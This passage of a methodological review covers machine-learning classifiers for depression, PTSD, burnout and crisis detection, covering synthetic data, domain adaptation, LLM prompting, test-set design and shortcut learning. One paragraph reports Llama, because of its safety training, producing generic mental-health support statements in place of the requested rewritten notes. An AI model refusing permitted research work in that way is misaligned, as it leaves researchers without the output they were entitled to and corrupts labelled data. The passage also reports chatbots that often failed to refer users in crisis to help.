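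Some studies use only synthetic text. In *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings*, a language model writes self-reports to match given questionnaire scores, and a BERT-based model learns to recover the scores from the text. High accuracy here means that the generator expresses the scores consistently. The study proposes the method for developing and comparing models, and leaves its use on patients' writing to later work.

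### Uniform style and stock symptoms

Synthetic text can resemble clinical text in reading level but differ from it in vocabulary. Garg and colleagues' synthetic notes had a US school grade level of 15.1 on a standard readability formula, close to the 14.9 of real notes from the Mayo Clinic and far from the 7.3 of the Reddit posts. But their vocabulary was much more repetitive, with a ratio of different words to total words of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the Mayo notes.

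That ratio falls as a collection grows, so it isn't enough on its own. The researchers also converted each text to numbers that represent its meaning and measured how much the texts differed. The average difference was 0.46 for the synthetic notes and about 0.7 for both the Mayo notes and the Reddit posts. Subject matter may explain part of this gap, since the synthetic notes all came from two forums, on depression and suicide. But the Reddit posts came from the same forums and were much more varied.

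Stereotyped content is easy to find by counting words. In Lorge and colleagues' synthetic notes, 80% of the passages about an additional mental illness mentioned anxiety, and 70% of those about substance abuse mentioned alcohol. The instructions hadn't suggested anxiety, so that pattern came from the generator. A classifier trained on these notes might miss an eating disorder or a heroin addiction. These counts are most useful when compared with the same counts from real notes, because anxiety and alcohol problems are common among real patients too.

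Stereotypes can also vary with the patient's background. To study this, *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (2024) compared human writing about the causes of depression with GPT-3's, varying race and gender in the generated text. Background matters because markers such as "I" indicated depression in White Facebook users but not in Black users, and a generator could easily give everyone the same markers.

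*Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) examined synthetic mental-health assessments, letters, referrals and care plans. The texts were coherent and used suitable terminology, but their style diverged from that of clinical writing. They also lacked clinical detail and contained errors about medication and diagnostic procedures.

### Wrong labels and missing mild cases

The simplest way to check the labels is to have people read a sample. Lorge and colleagues read 100 passages that GPT-3.5 had labelled as showing a factor was absent, and found that the factor was present in up to 30% of them. For instance, GPT-3.5 had labelled "There has been improvement in symptoms" as a lack of improvement. In Ghanadian and colleagues' study, two annotators changed 11% of the generated labels in a sample.

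Rewriting real records can also change their meaning. Medical students compared about 1,000 of Ive and colleagues' artificial sentences with the originals. Only about 1% contradicted the diagnosis, but one of these turned a note that a man was not experiencing low mood into a statement that he was.

Safety training in the generator can cause another kind of error. Garg and colleagues read 49 of Llama's outputs that had lost many of the marked phrases. More than half were general statements about mental-health support instead of notes. Those statements would still carry the label of the original post. If they were more common for posts with low self-esteem, a classifier could learn to recognise the generator's refusals.

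Mild and ambiguous cases are harder to generate than clear ones. Ghanadian and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for posts at four levels of risk. ALBERT trained on these posts had an F1 of 0.43 on real posts, or 0.27 when the instructions to GPT-3.5 included examples. Training on real posts gave an F1 of 0.87. Their published examples for the two-level task suggest a reason. The suicidal writers are in despair, while the non-suicidal ones have found therapy, friends or a job. None of the examples describes someone who is bullied and miserable but not suicidal, though a clinic would see many such people.

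Strict quality control can make this worse. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) describes about 1,308 generated texts that hint at suicidal thoughts without naming them. The researchers kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it contained such thoughts. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the texts on which careful readers disagree. Testing a classifier on real texts and reporting results separately for each level of severity would show whether it can handle such cases.

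### Copies of private records

A generator trained on real records can repeat them. To measure this, Ive and colleagues took 1,000 training sentences that each contained a rare two-word phrase, and had the network regenerate each one from its key phrases. The rare phrase appeared in 48% of the outputs. It was among the key phrases for 40% of the sentences, so in at least 8% the network reproduced it from the training data.

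The researchers consider the risk low because they can filter the key phrases before using them. Without that filter, the method passes on many rare phrases by design. These records no longer contained names, but an unusual event can still identify a patient.

Kang and colleagues instead converted the summaries to numbers and measured how far each synthetic summary was from the most similar real one. The average distance was 7.11, compared with 5.91 between a real summary and its nearest real neighbour. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the measure could still miss a single copied detail, such as a rare job, in an otherwise new story.

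Lorge and colleagues avoided the problem by giving GPT-3.5 no patient records. GPT-3.5 therefore had no examples of how the hospital's doctors write, which contributed to the low first score.

### When more text helps

Synthetic text is most promising when real examples are rare or confidential. In Lorge and colleagues' first 1,000 synthetic notes, only six passages stated that a patient's illness was not severe. Asking for more statements about absent factors raised that number to 488. The final classifier recognised such passages in real notes with an F1 of 0.78, though the test included only seven. Passages about a lack of improvement rose from 78 to 721, but F1 on 19 real ones was just 0.25. This was one of the labels that GPT-3.5 had often got wrong, and generating more examples doesn't correct those errors.

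Synthetic text helps less when real examples are plentiful. Lorge and colleagues cite a study by Guevara and colleagues that added 1,800 synthetic sentences to more than 30,000 real ones about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and employment. Adding them did not consistently improve performance, and training on the synthetic sentences alone gave an F1 below 0.1. Lorge and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which generated interviews improved detection of post-traumatic stress disorder by 10%.

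Generating more text from the same instructions mostly repeats what the generator already produces. If 80% of its passages about additional illnesses mention anxiety, another 10,000 notes will mainly add more mentions of anxiety. More detailed instructions can help, but how much depends on the generator. When Ghanadian and colleagues included their 14 topics in the instructions, F1 on the Reddit test rose from 0.49 to 0.78 with Llama 2's posts but stayed at 0.79 with GPT-3.5's.

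Most of these results come from generators much weaker than those of late 2026. The journal version of Lorge and colleagues' study, *Detecting the clinical features of difficult-to-treat depression using synthetic data* (2025), uses GPT-3.5 and gives the same main scores, so it isn't a new test. Current models follow instructions much better and would probably make fewer errors with negation and levels of risk. They could also imitate telegraphic notes if given examples. But even a better generator has no information about how common each complaint is in a particular clinic, or how much its patients leave unsaid, unless someone supplies it.

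## Text from the target setting and large language models

Developers can train classifiers directly on the clinic's own messages, notes and survey answers, which contain the information that a text generator lacks. They can also avoid scraped data by using a large language model, which can classify text from written instructions without training labels.

### Three ways to use a clinic's own text

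Continued pretraining needs no labels. Developers take a network such as BERT, which was originally trained to predict hidden words, and train it on the same task with the clinic's texts. To fill the gap in "Denies anhedonia, no ___", the network has to learn how doctors abbreviate. The developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples, which may still come from the web.

Developers can fine-tune a classifier on labelled clinic texts so that it learns what counts as depression in that clinic. A few hundred examples can bring a large gain, as they did with Pall and Yadav's Reddit comments and tweets. Developers can also mix clinic texts with scraped ones, but 200 clinic answers would make up only 0.4% of a training set with 50,000 forum posts. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* analyses the remedy of minimising a weighted average of the errors on the two sets. If each set gets half the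 weight, one clinic answer counts as much as 250 forum posts. Giving the clinic answers more weight reduces the influence of misleading forum labels but makes the result depend more on chance, because 200 people may not be typical.

Reweighting keeps the scraped examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the clinic's texts. To set the weights, a developer can train a second classifier to tell forum posts from clinic texts, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a forum post a 20% chance of coming from the clinic, the post's weight is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A post with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4. Neither this method nor the word-frequency correction that recovered a third of the performance drop between Facebook and text messages requires labels for texts from the target setting.

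### Why unlabelled text can't repair a label

Reweighting and continued pretraining bring the classifier closer to the clinic's language, but they don't change the meaning of the labels. A bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, shows why this matters. Kouw and Loog's bound compares a source-trained classifier with the best one for the target, while this one limits the target error itself:

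target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + joint error

As before, the divergence is a distance between the two kinds of text, and the joint error is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier could achieve.

The proof compares the trained classifier with a compromise, the classifier with the lowest total error on source and target texts combined. If the trained classifier is wrong about a target text, either the compromise is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement can be higher on target texts than on source texts by at most half the divergence. On source texts, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The trained classifier's target error is therefore at most its source error plus the compromise's total error plus half the divergence.

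Suppose a forum and a clinic have the same mix of texts, and a fifth of the texts in each mention starting antidepressants. All of these texts count as depressed in the forum dataset, none do under the clinic's questionnaire, and the labels for all other texts agree. The divergence is 0, and a classifier can reach a source error of 0. But either label for an antidepressant text is wrong in one of the two settings, so the joint error is 0.20. A classifier that makes no errors on the forum is wrong about 20% of the clinic's texts, which is the most the bound allows.

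Of fifty labelled clinic texts, about ten would mention antidepressants, and all ten would be labelled "not depressed". This would make it obvious that mentioning antidepressants isn't a reliable sign of depression in the clinic. Another million unlabelled clinic texts wouldn't help, because they would look just like the forum posts.

*Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) points out that the joint error doesn't depend on which classifier a developer trains, so further training can't reduce it. Measuring it usually requires some labelled target text, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). Researchers tend to assume that it is small and ignore it, as *UDALM* (2021) describes. That assumption is reasonable for product reviews, because a negative label means much the same thing for one product as for another, but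 it is much less reasonable for depression, where the meaning of the label often changes between datasets.

Making the two kinds of text look alike can even make a classifier worse. A classifier that ignored every word would reduce the divergence between them to 0, but it could only flag everyone or no one.

### Depression concerns in cancer patients' messages

The best-known model made by continued pretraining in this field is MentalBERT, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues built by training BERT further on posts from Reddit's mental-health forums. This adapts the model to the subject of mental health, but the text still comes from the web. Junias and colleagues tested a similarly adapted version of RoBERTa on the DAIC interviews, and it did poorly.

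The most direct test of whether extra Reddit text helps with messages from patients comes from van Buchem, de Hond and colleagues (2024), in *Applying natural language processing to patient messages to identify depression concerns*. They used 6,600 messages that 3,312 patients of Stanford's cancer centre had sent to their care teams through a secure portal between 2009 and 2022. They picked half of the messages at random and, to get enough worrying ones, chose the other half using lists of alarming and concerning words written by a social worker and a data scientist.

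Seven health professionals labelled the messages as concerning for depression or not, using a definition the team had developed with oncologists, medical students and a social worker. All seven labelled the same 100 messages, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.38. Leaving out one annotator changed this to between 0.32 and 0.52, depending on which one was left out.

The researchers made RedditBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on a million posts from Reddit's depression forum. They preferred this to a version of BERT for medical records because patients write to their doctors in everyday language. They then fine-tuned ordinary BERT and RedditBERT on 5,693 labelled messages and tested them on the other 907, of which 90 were concerning. The last row is added for comparison.

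| Classifier | AUC (95% range) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 (0.74–0.83) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 (0.78–0.87) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| BERT | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| RedditBERT | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| *No training: flag every message* | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

(The paper's abstract gives the AUCs of BERT and RedditBERT the wrong way round.)

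The difference between BERT and RedditBERT was not significant. Based on precision and recall, RedditBERT found five or six more of the 90 concerning messages than BERT and raised about 30 more false alarms. Further pretraining on a million Reddit posts therefore made little difference once the classifier had several thousand labelled messages. Logistic regression, which has no pretraining, reached 0.79 with those messages alone. Van Buchem and colleagues note that Ji, Zhang and colleagues also found no significant gain from continued pretraining in classifying depression.

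The extra pretraining text came from Reddit, so the study doesn't show that continued pretraining is useless. A hospital with years of unlabelled portal messages could pretrain on those instead, which would be a fairer test of the method. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on Reddit labels alone, so we can't tell how large the generalisation gap would have been.

The models would probably score somewhat lower in everyday use. The test set has 1.2 messages per patient, compared with 2.0 in the full collection, which suggests the researchers split the data by message and not by patient. Many patients would then have messages in both the training and test sets. The word lists also raised the share of concerning messages. If 3% of ordinary portal messages were concerning and RedditBERT's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.12. Its precision might be higher,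 since ordinary messages contain fewer alarming words and should be easier to rule out.

The abstract also reports that BERT showed bigger differences between demographic groups than RedditBERT. This is true of AUC by sex and ethnicity, but not of recall by race. RedditBERT found 79% of the concerning messages from White patients and 63% of those from Asian patients, while BERT found 67% and 75%. Both models found only a third of the concerning messages from Black patients, but the test set included just 16 Black patients.

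The label in this study reflects a professional's concern rather than a diagnosis. Patients whose messages RedditBERT flagged were more likely to receive a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant or a mental-health referral within the next year, but they were also more likely to have had one of these before. A third of all the patients had a previous depression diagnosis. When the team later added the classifier's output to a model that predicts depression, the predictions didn't improve. So the classifier can find messages in which patients sound depressed, but it may not give doctors much advance warning.

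### Instructions instead of training labels

*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) mentions MentaLLaMA as a model built specifically for this field. Its developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on social-media posts. The resulting model could explain the labels it gave, but it still learned the task from scraped examples.

Instead of training a classifier on scraped data, a developer can prompt a general-purpose model with written instructions and the text to classify, sometimes adding a few labelled examples. The model was pretrained on a great deal of web text, but it wasn't trained specifically to distinguish a depression forum from a cooking forum. The instructions can also define the label, which unlabelled text can't do.

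The most thorough test on clinical text is by Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*. They ran eleven language models on recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center. They compared the models' estimates with each person's own score on the PTSD Checklist, a questionnaire on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

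In the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 was given no examples, and its estimates correlated with these scores at 0.44. An older RoBERTa-based model trained specifically to predict checklist scores reached 0.42. GPT-5 reached 0.52 in a version that apparently prompted it for the total score directly instead of adding up its scores for four groups of symptoms. GPT-OSS, the best model on Chen and colleagues' primary-care transcripts, reached only 0.37 here, so their AUC of 0.77 is unlikely to be the best that current models can do.

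Prompting without any labels from these patients therefore matched or beat a trained model. Averaging the trained model's estimates with GPT-5's still raised the correlation to 0.57, the best result in the study.

### What the instructions need to contain

Kaliosis and colleagues also varied the information in the instructions. The table shows results from when Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) estimated the total score without examples.

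| Information in the instructions | Correlation with checklist score | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.44 | 11.0 |
| Definitions of the four symptom groups | 0.46 | 10.0 |
| Description of the study and participants | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| The interview questions | 0.41 | 12.3 |
| Summary of how scores are distributed | 0.45 | 7.8 |

The summary of scores reduced the average error by almost a third but hardly changed the correlation. This suggests that Llama had already ranked the participants about as well as it could, and mainly lacked information about how high scores usually are in this group. Adjusting the finished estimates to fit the distribution of scores had much the same effect. This information came from questionnaires the participants had already filled in, so a clinic that has no such scores for its patients couldn't supply it.

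Including the interview questions made the results worse, which is surprising because an answer often makes little sense without its question. But these were long interviews, in which people presumably made the subject clear themselves, so the result may not apply to a one-line survey answer.

Two expert raters also read 187 of the transcripts and estimated each person's score. They agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96, but their estimates correlated with the checklist scores at only 0.44, compared with 0.53 for Llama and 0.59 for GPT-5 on the same transcripts. The experts evidently looked for the same signs, and those signs were an imperfect guide to what people reported on the checklist. GPT-5 used more of the information in the transcripts, but even a correlation of 0.59 explains only about 35% of the variation in scores.

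The checklist isn't a complete measure either. GPT-5's estimates helped predict participants' PTSD symptoms a year later, even after the researchers accounted for participants' current checklist scores. The effect was small (a correlation of 0.13), but it means that some of GPT-5's "errors" may reflect symptoms that the checklist missed.

The study also tested whether the models detected PTSD or just general distress, a test that Kelley and colleagues' Twitter model failed. For 705 participants who had also rated their negative emotions, the estimates correlated at 0.63 with PTSD scores and 0.38 with negative emotion. GPT-5's estimates separated people with and without a PTSD diagnosis with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for depression and 0.64 for anxiety. The estimates were therefore modestly specific to PTSD, though part of that specificity may come from the interviews if they led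 people to talk about the attacks.

### Essays by diagnosed patients

Prompting a large language model doesn't always work better than training a model. Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Disorders Detection in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on several sets of Russian texts. One set has 557 essays on the topic "Myself, others, world", 110 of them by people with clinically diagnosed depression and the rest by healthy volunteers. Another has social-media posts by 224 people who had completed the Beck Depression Inventory, a depression questionnaire. This second set leaves out everyone with a middling score, which makes the task easier than real screening.

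Because the texts were private, the researchers used only models they could run themselves, with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows each method's best macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and healthy groups.

| Method | Essays, clinical diagnosis | Social media, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model, five examples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.88 | 0.62 |
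| Fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Grammar and vocabulary measures | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Any model trained on the essays | – | 0.54 |

Trained models did far better than prompted ones on the essays. This may well be because clinical diagnoses give a clearer signal, as Kuzmin and colleagues suggest. The trained models could also have learned differences between the two groups that were unrelated to depression, such as how each was recruited, because the patients' essays came from a psychiatric research centre and the others from volunteers. A prompted model has little opportunity to learn such shortcuts from five examples.

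The last row fits this explanation. Models trained on the essays reached at most 0.54 on the social-media posts, where flagging people by coin toss would give about 0.50. Even with good clinical labels, the models didn't transfer. The label, the genre and the people all changed, so we can't tell which mattered most.

Prompting's lead on social media is also uncertain because the test set had only 45 people. The best prompted model correctly classified 22 of the 27 healthy people and 9 of the 18 depressed people. A change in three answers would have been enough to erase its lead over the fine-tuned model.

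### When annotators supply the truth

Models score much higher when they are graded against an annotator's judgment of the text. Raihan and colleagues tested seven language models on eight sets of social media or blog posts about depression or suicidal thoughts, in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Experts had labelled four of the sets, two had no expert labels, and the source of the labels is unclear for the other two.

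With the best model and instructions for each set, F1 was between 0.84 and 0.95. Seven of the sets had an earlier published result, and prompting did better on five, tied on one and did worse on one. This comparison somewhat favors the prompted models, because it uses the best of 21 combinations of model and instructions, picked after seeing the scores. Instructing the models to reason step by step and attend to emotion often helped. For example, it raised GPT-4o's F1 on the Russian posts from 0.76 to 0.87.

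These results show that language models can recognise what a post expresses in many languages, but not how well they would identify patients. The language of the instructions also matters. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 the same posts in English and Chinese. Both models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese.

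The closest study for employees' free text is *Using Large Language Models to Assess Burnout Among Health Care Workers*, by Omranian, He and colleagues, which analysed nurses' survey comments. They fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3 on 340 labelled comments and also gave it definitions and examples, so the study doesn't test prompting alone. The labels again came from annotators' reading of the text rather than a questionnaire, this time for three dimensions of burnout.

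When Llama was used to sort comments among the dimensions, it was right only 55% of the time, because exhaustion and depersonalisation (detachment from work) often appear together. With an improved procedure and 50 test comments per dimension, F1 was 0.85 for emotional exhaustion, 0.91 for depersonalisation and 0.78 for inefficacy. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with 25 of each 50 comments showing the dimension. If so, Llama found 16 of the 25 comments showing inefficacy. It applied that label to 11% of the full collection, so if its recall was the same there, the true share would be nearer 17%.

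The comments came from nurses who were unsure about or opposed to COVID-19 vaccination, and 71% came from nurses who were not actively working. Llama detected emotional exhaustion in half of the comments by inactive nurses over 65, almost the same share as among working nurses. Omranian and colleagues suggest that caring for relatives and the strain of the pandemic explain this. That may be right, but then much of the exhaustion Llama detected isn't burnout from work, even if the comments were labeled correctly.

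### What stronger models can and can't fix

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so its scores aren't the upper limit for language models. In the PTSD study, the correlation rose from 0.33 for OpenAI's 4o-mini to 0.38 for o3-mini and 0.44 for GPT-5. Tests of newer models mostly examine how they reply to people in distress. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in an obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help.

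Stronger models should make fewer mistakes about wording, idiom and context. A good current model can handle the abbreviations and negations in the note about the exhausted woman. It can also use the survey question to interpret her answer, "Tired mostly", if the developer includes the question.

But her answer leaves out her diagnosis, the antidepressant and the morning in the car outside work. A hospital could add her records to the model's input, but an employer wouldn't have them.

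A better model also can't fix unclear labels. The seven professionals in the cancer study often disagreed about which messages were concerning, so even an excellent reader would disagree with some of their labels. Clearer definitions and several annotators per message would improve such a test more than a stronger model would.

Local prevalence is also missing from the text. Someone who writes "Tired mostly" in a depression clinic is much more likely to be depressed than someone who writes it in a staff survey, but a model that receives only those words has to give both the same probability of depression. Adding the local prevalence to the instructions would help, but somebody has to measure it with questionnaires first.

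## Test sets drawn from the setting of use

The questionnaires that measure local prevalence can also show whether a classifier works in that setting. A clinic that collects questionnaire scores along with its patients' texts can label the texts with those scores and hold some out of training as an in-domain test set. The Swiss burnout survey provided such a test set, but its 17 respondents were too few to measure precisely how badly the web-text classifier failed.

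### Building the set

Suppose an occupational-health service wants to run a classifier on the open answers in its yearly staff survey and phone anyone it flags for depression. The service can start with the planned phone call, since that determines how much each kind of mistake matters. An unnecessary call takes up ten minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed case may leave an employee ill for months.

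Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a detector of crisis messages for Cerebral, an American online mental-health service. They asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20. If the detector's probabilities are accurate, flagging a message is worthwhile when its probability p of being a crisis is above 1/21, or about 0.05, because 20 × p then exceeds 1 − p.

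Next, the service needs a sample that resembles the answers it will receive. It can take everyone who answers in a given period, or a random selection of them. The sample should include answers like "Fine, thanks" and people with middling questionnaire scores. Searching for alarming words would find more cases for the same effort but would make the sample unrepresentative.

Everyone in the sample then needs a label from the same reference standard, the measure that counts as the truth. This could be a PHQ-9 filled in on the same day, ideally with a diagnostic interview for some respondents. If only flagged people get the interview, nobody finds the cases the classifier missed. The interviewers shouldn't see the classifier's output.

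The service also has to decide whether it is classifying texts or people. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, by Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, describes papers that classified single tweets but reported the results as if they had classified users. If the staff survey has four questions, the service needs a rule for turning four scores into one decision. A cautious rule that flags anyone with at least one alarming answer creates another chance of a false alarm with each question. If each answer from a healthy person has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 34% of healthy people (1 − 0.9⁴) will get a call.

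If the service also trains on its own text, all of one person's answers should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier might recognise an employee by a recurring complaint about a manager. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, also rules out any overlap in participants between training and test data.

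Finally, the team should lock away the test set before choosing a model, a threshold or a language-model prompt. Suppose 20 models would each find 75% of cases in the long run, and their errors are independent. On a test set with 20 cases, the best of them will probably find 18 or 19. A team that picks this model and reports its score will overstate its recall as 90% or more.

### How many cases are enough?

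A classifier that finds 15 of 20 cases has a recall of 0.75, but with so few cases luck matters a great deal. The simplest formula for a 95% interval is unreliable in small samples, so Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest a method that first adds two hits and two misses. In its usual form, the calculation is:

p = (15 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 0.71

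interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 24) = 0.53 to 0.89

If the classifier finds 150 of 200 cases, the interval narrows to between 0.69 and 0.80. Ten times as many cases make it only about three times narrower, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. In a workforce where 5% are depressed, 200 cases require about 4,000 respondents. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no wider than 0.1, which corresponds to a standard error (SE) of 0.1 / (2 × 1.96), or 0.0255. The number of people needed is then:

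N = recall × (1 − recall) / (SE² × prevalence)

For a recall of 0.75 and a prevalence of 5%, this gives about 5,760 people, 288 of them depressed. Few clinics could collect that many alone, but several could pool their data, which would also show how much results vary between clinics.

### What to report

The TRIPOD+AI checklist has 27 items. Among other things, it asks researchers to state who will use the model and for what, how well the data represent those patients, who made any subjective labels, and how the test setting differs from the training setting. For a classifier of clinical free text, the results should include at least:

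- the AUC
- recall and precision at the chosen threshold, with precision calculated for the prevalence expected in use
- calibration
- the same measures for subgroups, such as age groups and ethnic groups, with the number of cases in each
- the scores of a program that flags everyone

Each estimate needs a 95% interval. The checklist covers most of this but has no item for a trivial baseline. Collins and colleagues also warn that it is not a tool for judging a study's quality, so a team can complete every item and still have tested the classifier on people from outside the setting where it will be used.

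Recall estimates for subgroups are less precise because they rest on fewer cases. If a tenth of 200 cases come from one ethnic group, the estimate for that group depends on 20 people, and the confidence interval is again about as wide as 0.53 to 0.89.

### A crisis detector on a therapy platform

Cerebral's crisis detector looks for messages that may indicate suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury or domestic violence. It first searches for any of 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible", then uses a logistic regression model to score the messages that contain one. Swaminathan and colleagues trained the model on Cerebral's own messages instead of web text, using 721 labelled messages at first and 1,202 for the version in service.

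Fewer than 1% of patients' messages were about a crisis. To get enough of them, the researchers took half of their labelled messages from the week before a recorded crisis. They tested the first version on 481 messages from this labelled set, then ran a second test on all 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022.

| | Enriched test | All messages from one month |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages | 158 (33%) | 557 (0.5%) |
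| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| *Precision if it flagged every message* | 0.33 | 0.005 |

Precision nearly doubled, although it usually falls when cases become rarer. The researchers attribute this to the harmless messages in the first test, many of which came from people close to a crisis, one of whom had written "I want nothing". Harmless messages in ordinary traffic are more often about things like appointments. An enriched test set can therefore make a classifier look worse than it is, as well as better.

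Based on its precision and recall, the model flagged roughly 800 messages in October, or 26 a day, and about a third were false alarms. Its predicted probabilities were less useful than its flags because the true odds of a crisis were only about a quarter of the predicted odds. This is unsurprising for a model trained on data in which 32% of messages were crises. Among patients aged 18 to 21, recall was also 0.98, but the interval was wide (0.87 to 1.00) because this group sent only about 40 crisis messages.

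Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The stated threshold is 0.01, but half of the harmless messages the model scored in October got 0.019 or more, so the detector should have flagged at least half of them. Yet the paper's specificity of 0.97 means it flagged 3%. Perhaps the service used a higher threshold than the one stated in the paper. The researchers also report that the AUC fell to 0.82 when they randomly removed harmless messages to match the first test. Random removal shouldn't change an AUC except by chance, so something else must have differed in that analysis.

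Recall is the least certain result. Crisis specialists reviewed the flagged messages, but an unflagged message counted as harmless unless staff reported it. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages was an unreported crisis, the classifier missed about 100 more cases and its recall was about 0.82. Reading 3,000 random unflagged messages without finding a crisis would be just about enough to rule out a rate that high.

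When the detector was in use, specialists dealt with flagged messages in a median of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before that, responses took more than nine hours on average. The study had no control group and did not measure whether patients fared better.

### Service tests from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Simulations* searches more actively for missed cases. It samples 20,000 real conversations between opted-in users and Ash, a mental-health chatbot, from September and December 2025. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own risk classifier had not. The main measure is the share of confirmed cases in which neither the classifier nor the chatbot offered crisis resources.

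This method still can't find cases that both programs overlook. The two months also aren't directly comparable, because one flag from the four judgments was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists in September, but three were needed in December.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a prospective study from 2026, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 reads the transcript of each conversation with a chatbot called Sona after it ends. If the model finds evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others, it raises an alert, and a clinician assesses how serious the risk is. This gives the flagged conversations a much better label than an annotator could give by reading the text. But because alerts come only after a conversation ends, Sona itself has to respond safely during it.

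A test on real service data can still be unrealistic. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* reports an F1 of 0.80 for identifying high-risk calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China. But 526 of the 1,057 calls were high-risk, so flagging every call would give an F1 of 0.66. The published interval for F1, 0.802 to 0.808, is far too narrow to reflect chance differences between samples of callers, because even with all 526 high-risk calls in the test set, recall alone would have a margin of about ±0.03.

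### When the interviewer gives the answer away

Clinical text can contain shortcuts too. In the DAIC interviews, a virtual interviewer called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, talks to people who have filled in the PHQ-8. Ellie has 191 fixed prompts, from "uh huh" to questions about sleep. Several teams had reported good results after adding these prompts to their classifiers' input, reasoning that they give context to the answers.

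Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by training separate models on the participants' answers and on Ellie's prompts. They trained on 107 interviews and tested on 35, including 12 with depressed people. They used two kinds of model, a version of BERT for long documents and a network that links each interview to the words in it. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published F1 scores.

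| Model | Input | Macro-F1 | Depressed people flagged, of 12 | Others flagged, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT for long documents | Participants' answers | 0.72 | 8 | 5 |
| BERT for long documents | Ellie's prompts | 0.84 | 10 | 3 |
| Word network | Participants' answers | 0.85 | 11 | 4 |
| Word network | Ellie's prompts | 0.88 | 11 | 3 |
| Two word networks that must agree | Both | 0.90 | 10 | 1 |

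The word network's results with answers and with prompts differ by one person, so they don't show that the prompts are more informative. But it is remarkable that a model can do this well without any of the participant's words.

The models had learned to rely on Ellie's follow-up questions. When participants say they have been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asks how long ago and whether they still go to therapy. Most of these questions come in the second half of the interview. BERT scored 0.84 with the prompts from that half alone, but 0.60 with those from the first half. A classifier that relies on such questions would be little help in finding people without a diagnosis, or in a clinic where staff ask different questions.

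Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 controls. The long-document model scored 0.98 with the interviewers' words and 0.79 with the participants'. Some of the signal in the interviewers' text may come from pauses rather than questions, because the researchers used speech-recognition software to transcribe whatever lay between the participants' turns. In an English collection they processed the same way, one interviewer's line reads "Thanks for watching!", a phrase such software sometimes produces from silence.

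Their results also show why a test set should stay unused until a model's settings are final. They chose each model's settings on the same 35 DAIC interviews, then tested the models on 47 others. The word network's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with Ellie's prompts and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the participants' answers. The long-document model now did worse with the prompts (0.53) than with the answers (0.68). The shortcut is less dependable than it first seemed, and the earlier record score of 0.90 would probably have fallen too.

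Developers can check for this kind of shortcut by training a model on everything except the patient's own words. If that model does well, the label can be predicted from the rest of the data. Using the same survey questions for everyone avoids the problem, unless only people with worrying scores are shown follow-up questions.

### What counts as the truth

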